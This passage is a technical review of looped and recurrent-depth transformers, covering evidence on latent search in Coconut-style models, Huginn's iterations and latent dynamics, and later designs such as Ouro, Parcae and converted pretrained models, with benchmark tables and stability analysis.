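| Fine-tuned GPT-2, fixed tokens | Aswal and colleagues | 95.4% | 95.6% |
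| Fine-tuned GPT-2, Coconut | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| From scratch, 2 layers, vectors of 768 numbers | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 12 layers, vectors of 320 numbers | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 72.4% | 70.0% |

Removing the latent vectors hardly affects the fine-tuned models' performance on this task. But a model can sometimes switch to another method when its usual one is unavailable, so removal alone doesn't show that the vectors were unused. Aswal and colleagues therefore also used activation patching with the vectors in place. Restoring the original activations at the prompt positions largely recovered the original answer, while restoring them at the latent positions didn't recover it at all. On arithmetic word problems, however, removing the vectors cut the Coconut model's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

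Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer a simpler reading of the original evidence. In their fine-tuned Coconut models, the node with the highest probability after the first latent step is usually already the final answer, so the narrowing that looked like a search may only be growing confidence in that answer. They also trained single models that could answer with or without latent steps, and the two modes did equally well on ProsQA. Coconut's advantage over models that answer directly therefore probably comes from its training on worked solutions.

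The models trained from scratch provide better evidence of superposition. In the two-layer model of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, the latent vectors gave substantial probability both to the correct next node and to its wrong neighbours. But the fall to 13.8% without the vectors exaggerates how much the search contributed. Choosing a candidate at random would score 50%, so the model must often have failed to name either candidate. Training also encouraged the model to spread probability across nodes. At each stage it had to predict the next node on the correct path, and when it couldn't yet tell which branch was correct, its best prediction was to divide the probability among the branches.

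Cheng and Zhang's latent variants never had such intermediate targets, so their frontier is less likely to be a product of the training signal. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) also scored only the final answer in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, using graphs where counting links can't help. Each problem consists of a random tree and an identical copy with different labels, with the two candidates at matching positions, one in each tree. A two-layer model reached 99.9% accuracy on paths of up to 16 hops when the path length and the number of latent vectors grew together during training. When it trained with all the vectors and full-length paths from the start, it scored 47.8%, no better than chance.

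Gatmiry and colleagues then replaced the earlier vectors with random noise. When they restored the original last vector, the model still reached its answer. Restoring one vector partway through was also enough for the model to rebuild the rest of the chain. The latest vector therefore carries the state of the computation, but these tests don't show whether that state contains several branches. Their training may also have indirectly favoured a frontier, because they hid the candidates in three quarters of the examples. Without them, a model does best by spreading its prediction over all nodes at the right distance.

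### A search without backtracking

The bottleneck-latent model meets the definition of internal search better than any of the looped transformers in the previous section. The evidence that it holds several branches at once is weaker than the evidence for the other parts of the definition, because the link exchanges altered only the chain to the answer and its counterpart on the other side. The comparison with frontiers includes the side branches, but it is a correlation. A more direct test would remove a dead-end branch such as C from the latent state and check that only this branch disappears from later steps.

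Even if the model holds every branch, this is one of the easier kinds of search, because the frontier can never contain more nodes than the graph has, and the long test graphs have 28. In a hard Sudoku, the combinations of guesses soon become too many to store, so a solver has to backtrack. Cheng and Zhang's model doesn't need to backtrack, and their experiments show no sign that it ranks branches or returns to an earlier one.

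Other latent models may come closer to that. Zhu and colleagues found that their model gave more attention to links on the correct path than to other links leaving the frontier, which could be a form of ranking. But Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* that fine-tuned models often dropped candidate paths before exploring them far enough, and didn't reliably end up favouring the correct one. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different recurrent model backtracked on 32% of questions, meaning that it moved towards one answer and then switched to another. Iterative refinement could produce the same change.

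## Huginn, a language model that runs a variable number of iterations

Geiping and colleagues built Huginn to see whether a looped transformer could work as a general language model. They trained it on ordinary text, code and mathematics, only to predict the next token, or word fragment, whereas the small models in the last two sections were each trained on one task that takes several steps. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, and the user can choose the number of iterations for each run. Nothing in its training specifies what those iterations should compute.

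### From prompt to prediction

Geiping and colleagues call the two layers that encode the prompt the prelude, the four looped layers the recurrent block, and the last two layers the coda. The loop starts from random noise and follows the update rule s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) from the first section. After r iterations, the coda C turns the last state into p, which contains a probability for every possible next token:

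p = C(s_r)

This equation is misprinted in the paper as p = R(s_r), since the coda produces the output in both the paper's text and its diagram.

The state and the encoded prompt each hold 5,280 numbers per token. At the start of every iteration, a learned matrix merges them into one vector of the same size, which then passes through the four layers. This is the input injection that Bansal and colleagues used in their deep thinking networks. In smaller models, adding the encoded prompt to the state worked just as well, but the learned matrix worked best at full size.

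The effective depth, which is 132 at 32 iterations, falls to 68 at 16 and to 8 at one.

Geiping and colleagues start the loop from noise to encourage path independence, meaning that the loop behaves the same way wherever it begins. They also tried giving the block the current iteration number, as in the link-following models of Sesodia and colleagues. Those versions could not extrapolate, so Huginn's block does not receive this number.

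### Training with a random number of iterations

If a looped model always trains with the same number of iterations, it may work only at that number. Huginn's training therefore draws a new number at each step, in two stages:

τ ~ Normal(log 32 − 1/8, 1/2), then r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

The first stage picks a typical length for the run, and the second picks a whole number near it. The draws have a mean of about 32 and a median of roughly 29, and a few are much larger.

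Training adjusts Huginn's parameters by working backwards from the prediction error through only the last eight iterations, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the run. The prelude still learns, because its output enters each of those eight iterations. But in a run of 32, the error isn't traced back through the first 24. Training directly rewards a block that can improve a state within eight iterations, which seems more likely to produce repeated correction than a plan spread over 32. It doesn't rule out such a plan, since all the iterations share the same weights.

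The first two attempts at full size failed. In the first, each iteration mixed information between positions until every token had nearly the same vector, and the model stopped improving. Geiping and colleagues then changed the normalisation, rescaled the input and introduced the learned matrix. The second run started similarly but recovered. However, its predictions were equally good with 1 and with 32 iterations, because the model had learned to ignore the incoming state and work from the encoded prompt alone. The third run used the original arrangement of normalisation steps and a lower learning rate, and its predictions improved with more iterations. It continued for 795 billion tokens and produced Huginn.

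### Scores at one iteration and at thirty-two

Geiping and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent model that has the same eight layers but passes through the middle block only once, using the same data. They stopped training it at 180 billion tokens, so the fairest comparison is with Huginn at the same point in training. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. The ARC challenge set has hard science questions, and SciQ mostly requires recall of scientific facts. All scores are percentages.

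| Test | Twin, 180B tokens | Huginn, 180B, 1 iteration | Huginn, 180B, 32 iterations | Huginn, 800B, 1 iteration | Huginn, 800B, 32 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with worked examples | 1.8 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 9.0 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 34.8 / 42.1 |
| HellaSwag | 37.3 | 29.2 | 48.8 | 29.3 | 65.2 |
| ARC challenge | 27.0 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| SciQ | 73.2 | 54.1 | 80.6 | 47.1 | 93.5 |

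The first GSM8K figure counts only answers in the expected format, and the second is more lenient. After training on 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored about five times as high as its twin on GSM8K, but its relative lead on SciQ was much smaller. This resembles Saunshi and colleagues' finding that looping helps reasoning more than factual recall.

But the two models didn't use the same amount of computation. Huginn at 32 iterations applies 132 layers to each token, while the twin applies eight. The result shows that the loop's extra computation is of some use, but an unlooped model with the same amount of computation might have done as well or better. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Its general scores were roughly those of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters trained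 on about three times as much text.

Huginn's rise from 0 to 34.8 on GSM8K is weak evidence that it reasons better the longer it runs, because it almost never trained with one iteration. At that setting it applies the same number of layers as its twin, yet it scores lower on all four tests. A one-iteration score therefore mostly measures the effect of cutting short a computation that normally takes about 30 iterations. Ordinary transformers also fail when cut short. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) ran only the first 14 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math, an unlooped model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens its prediction is spread across, rose to about 13,000.

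Huginn's later iterations seem to add information, not just correct the confidence with which the coda reads an answer already present in the early states. Dau and colleagues tested this by rescaling the model's confidence separately for each number of iterations, and the gap between early and later iterations hardly changed. Most of the information arrives early, though. Huginn's loss, a measure of its prediction error, fell by 1.84 between 1 and 32 iterations, and only about 0.001 of that came after the 16th.

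Huginn shows little sign of gains well beyond its training range, which would be better evidence of open-ended reasoning. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks did show such gains when run for thousands of iterations. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn GSM8K problems and told it to answer immediately, without writing out its steps. It scored 3.1% with 4 iterations, 4.9% with both 32 and 128, and 4.6% with 256. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports a similar plateau on a task about circuits, with 44.8% at 32 iterations and 45.1% at 256. On a multi-hop task, Huginn stayed at or near zero at every setting.

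The results of Lu and colleagues also change how to read the GSM8K row in the table. In that test, Huginn writes out its reasoning and runs 32 iterations for each token. The loop makes Huginn better at reasoning in text, but when it has to do all the reasoning in the loop, it solves about one problem in twenty.

Scores at intermediate settings are harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues report 45.1% on HellaSwag at 8 iterations, 48.7% at 16 and 65.2% at 32, yet they describe performance on this test as near its peak at 8. Their OpenBookQA score falls from 26.8% at one iteration to 18.6% at four, below the 25% expected from guessing. Benchmark software often reports two accuracies, one of which adjusts for the length of each answer option. If the scores for 4 to 16 iterations are unadjusted and the others are adjusted, that would explain both oddities, and the HellaSwag jump between 16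 and 32 iterations would mostly reflect the change in scoring.

The number of iterations after which Huginn stops improving also depends on how many examples are in the prompt. On the ARC challenge set, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations with no examples, around 20 with one example, and around 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the model uses the extra iterations to extract information from the examples. This is plausible, since attention can bring information from the examples to the question each time a layer is applied. But the questions were no harder, so the result doesn't show that Huginn uses more iterations for harder reasoning. Both refinement and serial computation could produce this result.

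### Paths through the latent space

To see what the loop does, Geiping and colleagues recorded the latent state at individual tokens after each iteration. Each state has 5,280 numbers, too many to plot directly, so they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the states vary most and plotted the state's path along the first six.

Many tokens converged to a fixed point. Others circled repeatedly in what Geiping and colleagues call an orbit. A clear example was the "3" in a word problem about someone who makes a three-egg omelette every morning. Still others, such as the word "wronged" in a request for help with making a bomb, drifted steadily in one direction. When the researchers restarted the model from up to five different noise states, each token followed the same kind of path.

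"Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning" suggests that orbits may help with arithmetic, because researchers have found periodic patterns in ordinary transformers trained on it, and that the model could use a drift to count iterations. Both ideas are guesses based on a few plots, and nobody stopped an orbit to test whether doing so caused arithmetic errors.

The paper's motivation includes the hope that latent reasoning would explore several directions at once, but none of its experiments tests for competing answers in the state. The orbits aren't evidence of them, because a path can turn in a space of thousands of dimensions without moving from one candidate answer to another. The "3" is also part of the question, so the model isn't choosing its final answer at that position. The restarts are slight evidence against one kind of search, in which the random starting state decides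 which candidate the model tries first, because different starts should then sometimes lead to different paths.

Later measurements differ on how often the state settles. Dau and colleagues found that the size of each update, relative to the state, fell from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 iterations. A small random disturbance they added partway through a run shrank by about 11% per iteration, a rate that would leave about a sixth of it after 16 iterations. Such shrinkage is expected when a loop is approaching an attractor.

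*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin et al., 2026) followed 2,585 token paths on seven kinds of task and found that none of them settled. The states kept moving without slowing, even after the decoded answer had stopped changing. Another group did see the updates shrink. A strict definition of settling would not explain this difference, although it might count an update of 2% as continued movement. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* also found that only 0.08% of paths made more than one full turn, so clear orbits may be much rarer than the published plots suggest.

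Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied the shape of such paths in a different model. They trained a 12-layer transformer about the size of GPT-2 and looped three parts of it separately: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank sharply over the first 5 to 10 iterations. Later in training, the angle between one step and the next settled at about 50 to 60 degrees, so the path curved. The move from one looped part to the next was much larger than a typical step inside a loop.

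Pappone and colleagues conclude that loops make fine adjustments to a representation while new layers make coarser changes. Huginn has only one looped block, so at most the claim about loops applies to it. Shrinking steps fit iterative refinement well but, like fixed points, they don't rule out a serial computation or a search that has finished. Pappone and colleagues describe their evidence as observational.

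### Stopping when the answer settles

If the prediction has stopped changing, further iterations are a waste of computation. Geiping and colleagues therefore compare the model's predictions after each pair of successive iterations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens v of p_i(v) × log(p_i(v) / p_{i-1}(v))

Here p_i(v) is the probability of token v after iteration i. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical, and the loop stops when it falls below 0.0005. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 91% and 9%. The divergence is about 0.00057, just above the threshold, so the loop continues.

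Huginn can use this rule without extra training, and doing so did not significantly change its score on a test of conversation. On exam questions from several subjects, it stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took 3.5 more iterations on average for questions about moral scenarios. Starting each new token from the previous token's final state instead of noise saved another one or two iterations.

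The rule has a cost, because the model must compute a full prediction after every iteration. Pappone and colleagues avoid this by looking only at the latent state. If Δ_i is the step from one state to the next, they compute

a_i = ‖Δ_i − Δ_{i-1}‖

which measures how much the step itself has changed, and they stop when this stays below a threshold for two iterations in a row. In their small model, loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality. A simpler rule, based on the length of the step, lost quality sharply at the loosest setting.

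Neither rule tests whether the answer is right. Viakhirev and colleagues gave Huginn last-digit arithmetic problems with numbers of one, two, three and four digits. The answer typically stopped changing after 12, 12, 10 and 12 iterations, respectively, so longer numbers didn't require more iterations. On another task, accuracy fell from 72% to 40% and then 23% as the chains got longer, but the answer stopped changing after nearly the same number of iterations. A model that worked through the chain link by link should need more iterations for longer chains, as the small link-following models do.

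Extra iterations could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On a task that involved carrying digits in addition, Huginn got 31% right with 4 iterations, 69% with 8, and none with 32 or more, when it gave the same wrong answer to every problem. The prompts were short and had no examples, so these scores probably understate what the model can do, but they show that the answer it settles on can be worse than an earlier one.

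Viakhirev and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the loop that pulled the states of longer runs back towards the state after eight iterations. The modified model could copy a digit perfectly after 128 iterations, whereas the original failed from the fourth iteration on. But the modified model did not do better than the original's best result at any number of iterations.

### Looking for intermediate results

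The plots and stopping times don't show what the states contain. Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in the states directly, using arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn works in steps, the intermediate result 6 should become readable before the answer 7, as in the staircases of Sesodia and colleagues.

They ran the model for 16 iterations and decoded its states in two ways. The logit lens applies the output layer directly, while what they call the coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens returned unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits from the same state. After the first layer, the results were reversed. The logit lens suits looped models in general, but in Huginn it can miss what the state contains at the end of each iteration, because the state normally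 passes through the coda before reaching the output layer.

Huginn answered only 19% of the sums correctly. From 2,000 questions, Lu and colleagues selected 67 that it answered correctly and where both the intermediate result and the final answer were single digits. Both digits rose in the rankings over the first few iterations, with the final answer generally ahead and no sign of the intermediate result coming first. In most examples the two swapped places at around the sixth iteration, which might mean that the model was revising its answer based on the intermediate result.

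This is weak evidence against a simple staircase. Lu and colleagues compared the digits only with the token "the", so both digits might have risen just because the model was predicting a number. Huginn may also have memorised sums this small, which would leave no intermediate step to find. Lu and colleagues don't rule out latent reasoning in a form their tools couldn't detect, and they recommend activation patching as a next step.

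In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) read the states with a more sensitive method and also intervened in them. Their lens estimates how a small change in an early state affects a later one, averaged over many texts, and uses this to translate the early state into a form that the output layer can read. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo was the top-ranked word by the second or third of 16 iterations and remained readable to the end. Harder questions took longer. On one question, which asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and the intermediate step, Italy, hardly appeared in its states.

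Tokyo stays readable for many iterations, but the state does not seem to hold it without continued input from the prompt. Wang and Reid tested this by leaving the latent state alone and, from a chosen iteration onwards, injecting the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 tests the model gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the change came as late as iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one was near the top within about four. When they stopped injecting any prompt after eight iterations, the answer became unreadable almost at once.

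The averaging rule for square roots would behave similarly if its injected 2 became a 3 halfway through. Huginn seems to work out the answer again from the prompt at every iteration, with a memory of about two iterations. A backtracking search would need a longer memory of the options it had rejected, unless it could reconstruct them from the prompt. But these prompts were short factual questions with one obvious answer, so the model had nothing to reject. Repeating the experiment on a problem with a tempting false start would better test whether Huginn can keep track of alternatives.

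## Later looped language models: Ouro, Parcae and converted models

Huginn's tests did not settle whether looping is a good use of computation in a language model, because its unlooped twin did far less computation. Three later designs allow better comparisons. Ouro loops its entire stack of layers a few times. Converted models start as ordinary pretrained transformers and continue training with some of their layers in a loop. Parcae keeps Huginn's arrangement of layers before, inside and after the loop, but limits how strongly the state can carry over from one iteration to the next.

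| | Ouro 1.4B | Converted TinyLlama | Parcae 770M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers before, in and after the loop | 0, 24, 0 | 4, 8, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Input injection | no | yes | yes |
| Iterations in training | 8, later 4 | random, average 4 to 32 | random, average 8 |
| Effective depth | 96 at 4 iterations | 40 at 4 iterations | 60 at 8 iterations |

### Ouro, which loops every layer

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They began with eight iterations but cut them to four after 3 trillion tokens because the loss kept spiking. At that point they also made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers and training all 48 further.

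Ouro makes a prediction after every iteration, and a small added component, the exit gate, estimates whether to stop there. Training minimises

loss = p_1 × L_1 + p_2 × L_2 + p_3 × L_3 + p_4 × L_4 − β × H(p)

where L_t is the prediction error after iteration t, p_t is the gate's probability of stopping there, and β sets the weight of the last term. H(p), the entropy, is highest when the four probabilities are equal. Without it, the gate would come to favour the last iteration, which predicts best. That iteration would then get most of the training and improve further, until the gate never stopped early. After extra training for the gate alone, Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU, a broad exam, with an average of 2.5 iterations, against about 67% with all four.

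Zhu and colleagues compare Ouro with unlooped models two to three times its size, such as Qwen3. BBH covers hard reasoning tasks, MATH500 competition mathematics, and HumanEval programming.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
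| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The smaller Ouro runs nearly all its parameters four times, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as an unlooped model with a little over five billion parameters. It therefore needs less memory than Qwen3 4B, but not less computation. Qwen3 was also trained on almost five times as much text, while Ouro's later training stages concentrated on mathematics, code and worked solutions. Ouro's large lead on MATH500 may be due as much to the data as to the loop.

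### Storing facts and combining them

The fairest baselines for Ouro come from small models that Zhu and colleagues trained to find out what looping improves. To measure how many facts a model can store, they generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, each with a gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. They trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on every biography 1,000 times, then calculated how many bits each model had memorised from the probabilities it assigned to the correct details. The models memorised about two bits per parameter, whether they used one iteration or four.

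The result was different for tasks that require combining facts. In one task, the model has to find the value of a nested arithmetic expression, such as (a × b) + c, as a remainder after division by 23, without writing out any steps. It has to remember the arithmetic rules and apply them in the right order. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for models trained on expressions of up to 10, 16 or 24 operations and tested on the longest ones.

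| Layers × iterations | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Every looped model beat the unlooped model with the same number of layers. The model with 12 separate layers is a stricter baseline because it does as much computation as the looped models. Models that looped two or three layers clearly beat it on the longest expressions, but the one that ran six layers twice did not. A 12-layer model could compute exactly what a looped model does by holding copies of the shared layers, so looping helps here by making the solution easier to find in training. Sesodia and colleagues' link-following models showed the same advantage, which also depended on having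 enough repetitions.

Looped models also needed fewer training examples to learn to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", where the model must recall one fact to know which fact to look up next. Zhu and colleagues suggest that looping helps because the model can go through its stored facts again after the first lookup, which would be serial computation.

Zhu and colleagues describe the process as a search through a graph of stored knowledge. They prove that a one-layer looped transformer can determine whether one item in such a graph leads to another, with most of the links stored in its weights and the rest given in the prompt. The loop joins shorter paths into longer ones, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. But the proof relies on a form of attention and a threshold operation that Ouro doesn't use, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof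 alone doesn't explain Ouro's scores.

In another experiment, the researchers read out the smaller Ouro model's judgement after each iteration on whether two questions mean the same thing. The judgements after the second and fourth iterations agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. The researchers conclude that the later iterations contribute to the decision and don't merely confirm an earlier one. However, two sets of random yes-or-no answers would agree on about 500 pairs. Agreement this low suggests that the model's overall preference moved from one label to the other, which is different from reconsidering each pair on its merits.

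### Converting an ordinary model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted existing models instead. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, they converted TinyLlama, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.2, each with about a billion parameters. This can work because a transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The vectors therefore keep a similar format throughout the model, so an earlier layer can use a late layer's output as its input.

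The converted TinyLlama keeps layers 1 to 4 and 11 to 22 of the original 22, drops layers 5 to 10, and loops layers 11 to 18. A new matrix combines the loop's state with the encoded prompt, as in Huginn. Gradually raising the average number of iterations during training saved computation without making the model worse.

McLeish and colleagues then trained the converted models and the unlooped originals on the same 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, in the same order. Unlooped TinyLlama scored 26.6% on GSM8K. A converted version trained with an average of four iterations scored 38.0% when run with four, and one trained with an average of 32 scored 45.0% when run with 32. This training made the models slightly worse at some other tasks. With a broader mixture of data, and a first phase of ordinary web text to repair the damage from removing layers, the converted model scored 51.2% on GSM8K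 against 45.2% for the original, and the two were level on MMLU.

This is a better comparison than Ouro's because the data are identical and the looped model has fewer parameters, though it still does more computation per token. When McLeish and colleagues plotted accuracy against training computation, the two kinds of model were similarly accurate at small budgets, but the looped ones kept improving after the original had levelled off.

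### Parcae and the condition for a stable loop

Looped models often fail in training because the state grows out of control. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced this to the way the loop combines the old state with the injected prompt. They split the update into a linear part and a remainder:

s_i = A s_{i-1} + B e + F(e, s_{i-1})

A and B are matrices, and F is everything that attention and the feed-forward networks add. Without F, this is the matrix version of the loop s_i = a·s_{i-1} + b·e from the first section, where the influence of the starting state fades if a is 0.5 but not if a is 1. The corresponding quantity for A is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along certain directions. Repeated multiplication by A shrinks the difference between any two states towards zero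 if the spectral radius is below 1, and makes some differences grow without limit if it is above 1.

In models like Huginn but with the normalisation of the state removed, the training runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while the successful ones stayed below 1. Parcae rules out the first case. Its A has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, each of the form

exp(−Δ × exp(a))

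where training chooses the number a and the positive step size Δ. With Δ = 1 and a = 0, the entry is about 0.37, and no other choice can take it to 1 or above. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates that Prairie and colleagues tried, whereas the unconstrained model did so only at the lowest.

The condition doesn't apply to every looped model. Blayney and colleagues point out that the equation holds only when the state itself isn't normalised as it passes through the layers. Parcae and the converted models meet this requirement. In three converted models, they measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 after training. The same calculation gives 0.24 for Huginn, but Huginn and Ouro rescale the state as they run, so the calculation is weak evidence of whether they are stable. Even in Parcae, the condition covers only the linear part, and F could still keep changing the state.

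Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and compared them with unlooped transformers that had the same number of parameters and the same training data. The largest Parcae was trained on 100 billion tokens. On Core, an average over many language tests, it scored 28.4 and its unlooped counterpart scored 25.5. The Parcae with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, almost as high as the unlooped model with 1.3 billion. But with eight iterations, this smaller Parcae applies 60 layers to each token, compared with 18 in an unlooped model of its size.

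### What an iteration is worth

Prairie and colleagues also compared models with the same number of parameters and the same computing budget, using the budget for either more iterations or more training text. At the smallest budget, the 140-million-parameter model did slightly better without looping, with a Core score of 7.9 against 7.6. At a budget 64 times larger, the looped version led by 16.2 to 15.0. The best number of iterations grew as roughly the 0.4 power of the budget and the best amount of text as the 0.78 power, so ten times the computation needs about 2.5 times the iterations and six times the text. This is good evidence that looping helps when memory limits the size of the model, but it doesn't show that looping is better than using the same computation on a larger model.

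How a loop compares with real extra layers depends on what one measures. Saunshi and colleagues looped a four-layer language model up to 12 times and found that accuracy followed

accuracy = α × log(D) + β

where D is the effective depth, and α and β are constants fitted to each group of tasks. Each doubling of depth adds the same number of points. On simple reasoning tasks, α was 1.19 times as large for looping as for adding separate layers.

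Looping looks much less worthwhile when models are judged on how well they predict ordinary text. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained small models that repeat each layer before moving on to the next. Looping recovered 35% of the benefit of real added depth in a three-layer model and 24% in a six-layer one. This is compatible with the earlier result, because predicting ordinary text draws heavily on stored facts, and the biography experiment suggests that looping doesn't increase how many facts a model can store.

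Kolokolov's models also show how training can determine what an iteration does. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scaled the contribution of every repeated pass. When training sometimes used only one pass, the gates fell to 0.1–0.5, so the first pass produced most of the result and later passes made small corrections. When training always used two to four passes, the gates stayed at 0.6–0.9 and each pass acted much like a full layer. Training with two to four passes also produced the best looped model. Whether a loop looks like iterative refinement may therefore depend partly on whether it was trained to give a usable answer after one iteration. This may not hold for Ouro. Its training also scores the first iteration, but the second iteration still made a large difference, raising the smaller model's MMLU score by about 19 points.

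### Past the trained number of iterations

In all three designs, the benefit of extra iterations largely stops near the number used in training, or earlier. For Parcae, Prairie and colleagues fitted the prediction loss after T iterations with

loss(T) = floor + Z × exp(−z × T / μ)

where μ is the average number of iterations in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. The floor depends on μ and the amount of training text, and no number of iterations at test time gets below it. Because T appears only as a fraction of μ, a model trained with 12 iterations needs twice as many as one trained with 6 to close the same share of its remaining gap. The number of training iterations set the pace in Zhang and colleagues' small models too.

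The converted TinyLlama trained with an average of 32 iterations gained nothing after the eighth, scoring 45.3% on GSM8K at 8 iterations and 45.0% at 32. Ouro got worse with more iterations. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on the ARC challenge set and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The "Thinking" version was further trained to write out long solutions.

| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
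|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, ARC challenge | 37.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 59.0 | 58.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

The second row probably falls so steeply because small errors accumulate over a long written solution, whereas an ARC question needs only one choice.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, studied such failures in a single looped layer that adds four-digit numbers. When they normalised only the layer's update to the state, the state grew with every iteration until the answers failed. When they normalised the whole state, it stayed bounded but settled at a point that gave wrong answers. Kolokolov saw a related failure in a model trained with exactly two passes. After further passes,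 the direction of its state settled, but its predictions got much worse.

Yang, Han and colleagues' remedy was to vary the number of iterations during fine-tuning and to penalize the spectral radius of the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in one state alters the next. The Jacobian includes the effect of attention and the feed-forward network, so unlike Parcae's condition, the penalty can also apply to Ouro. By the eighth iteration, ordinary Ouro 1.4B had fallen 20.5% from its best GSM8K score. The modified version still declined, but by 8.3% and from a higher peak.

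Training with more iterations doesn't always help either. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained separate seven-billion-parameter programming models with one, two, three and four iterations, each on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose from 43.0% with one iteration to 64.4% with two, then fell to 27.6% with three. Each model used the same number of iterations in testing as in training, so the drop isn't a failure to extrapolate.

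Part of the cause is LoopCoder's unusual design. To run iterations in parallel, it gives each token the preceding token's state from the previous iteration instead of its own. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that this mismatch stayed about the same size at every iteration, while the benefit of iterating shrank after the second. Later updates also tended to reverse earlier ones. Two iterations may well be best for this design, but the result doesn't show that ordinary loops have the same limit.

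### A cycle of stages inside each iteration

Blayney and colleagues compared the internal states of Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, a converted Llama and Parcae 770M. They ran each model for 128 iterations on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the 128th iteration. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae as their states settled, but Ouro's states kept drifting.

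When a block of several layers reaches a fixed point, the state still changes from layer to layer within the block. Suppose the block has three layers, B_1, B_2 and B_3, and returns the state X unchanged:

B_3(B_2(B_1(X))) = X

Applying B_1 to both sides shows that B_1(X) is also a fixed point of the sequence that starts with B_2 and ends with B_1. So each layer has its own fixed point, and the state follows the same closed path at every iteration. Blayney and colleagues proved that the attention patterns must settle along with the states, so each layer keeps attending to the same positions with the same weights.

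The path has recognisable stages. To track them, Blayney and colleagues scored how widely each layer spreads its attention, from 0 when it reads from a single position to 1 when it reads equally from all earlier ones. In an ordinary transformer, this score rises and falls in a typical pattern from the first layer to the last. Each iteration of Ouro repeated a similar pattern, much like the one across the full depth of an unlooped Llama. Parcae's pattern matched that of a version trained with one iteration. The converted Llama's loop repeated the middle stages of the original model, while the layers outside the loop performed the first and last stages. Huginn's pattern matched that of no familiar model, which the researchers attribute to its repeated normalisation.

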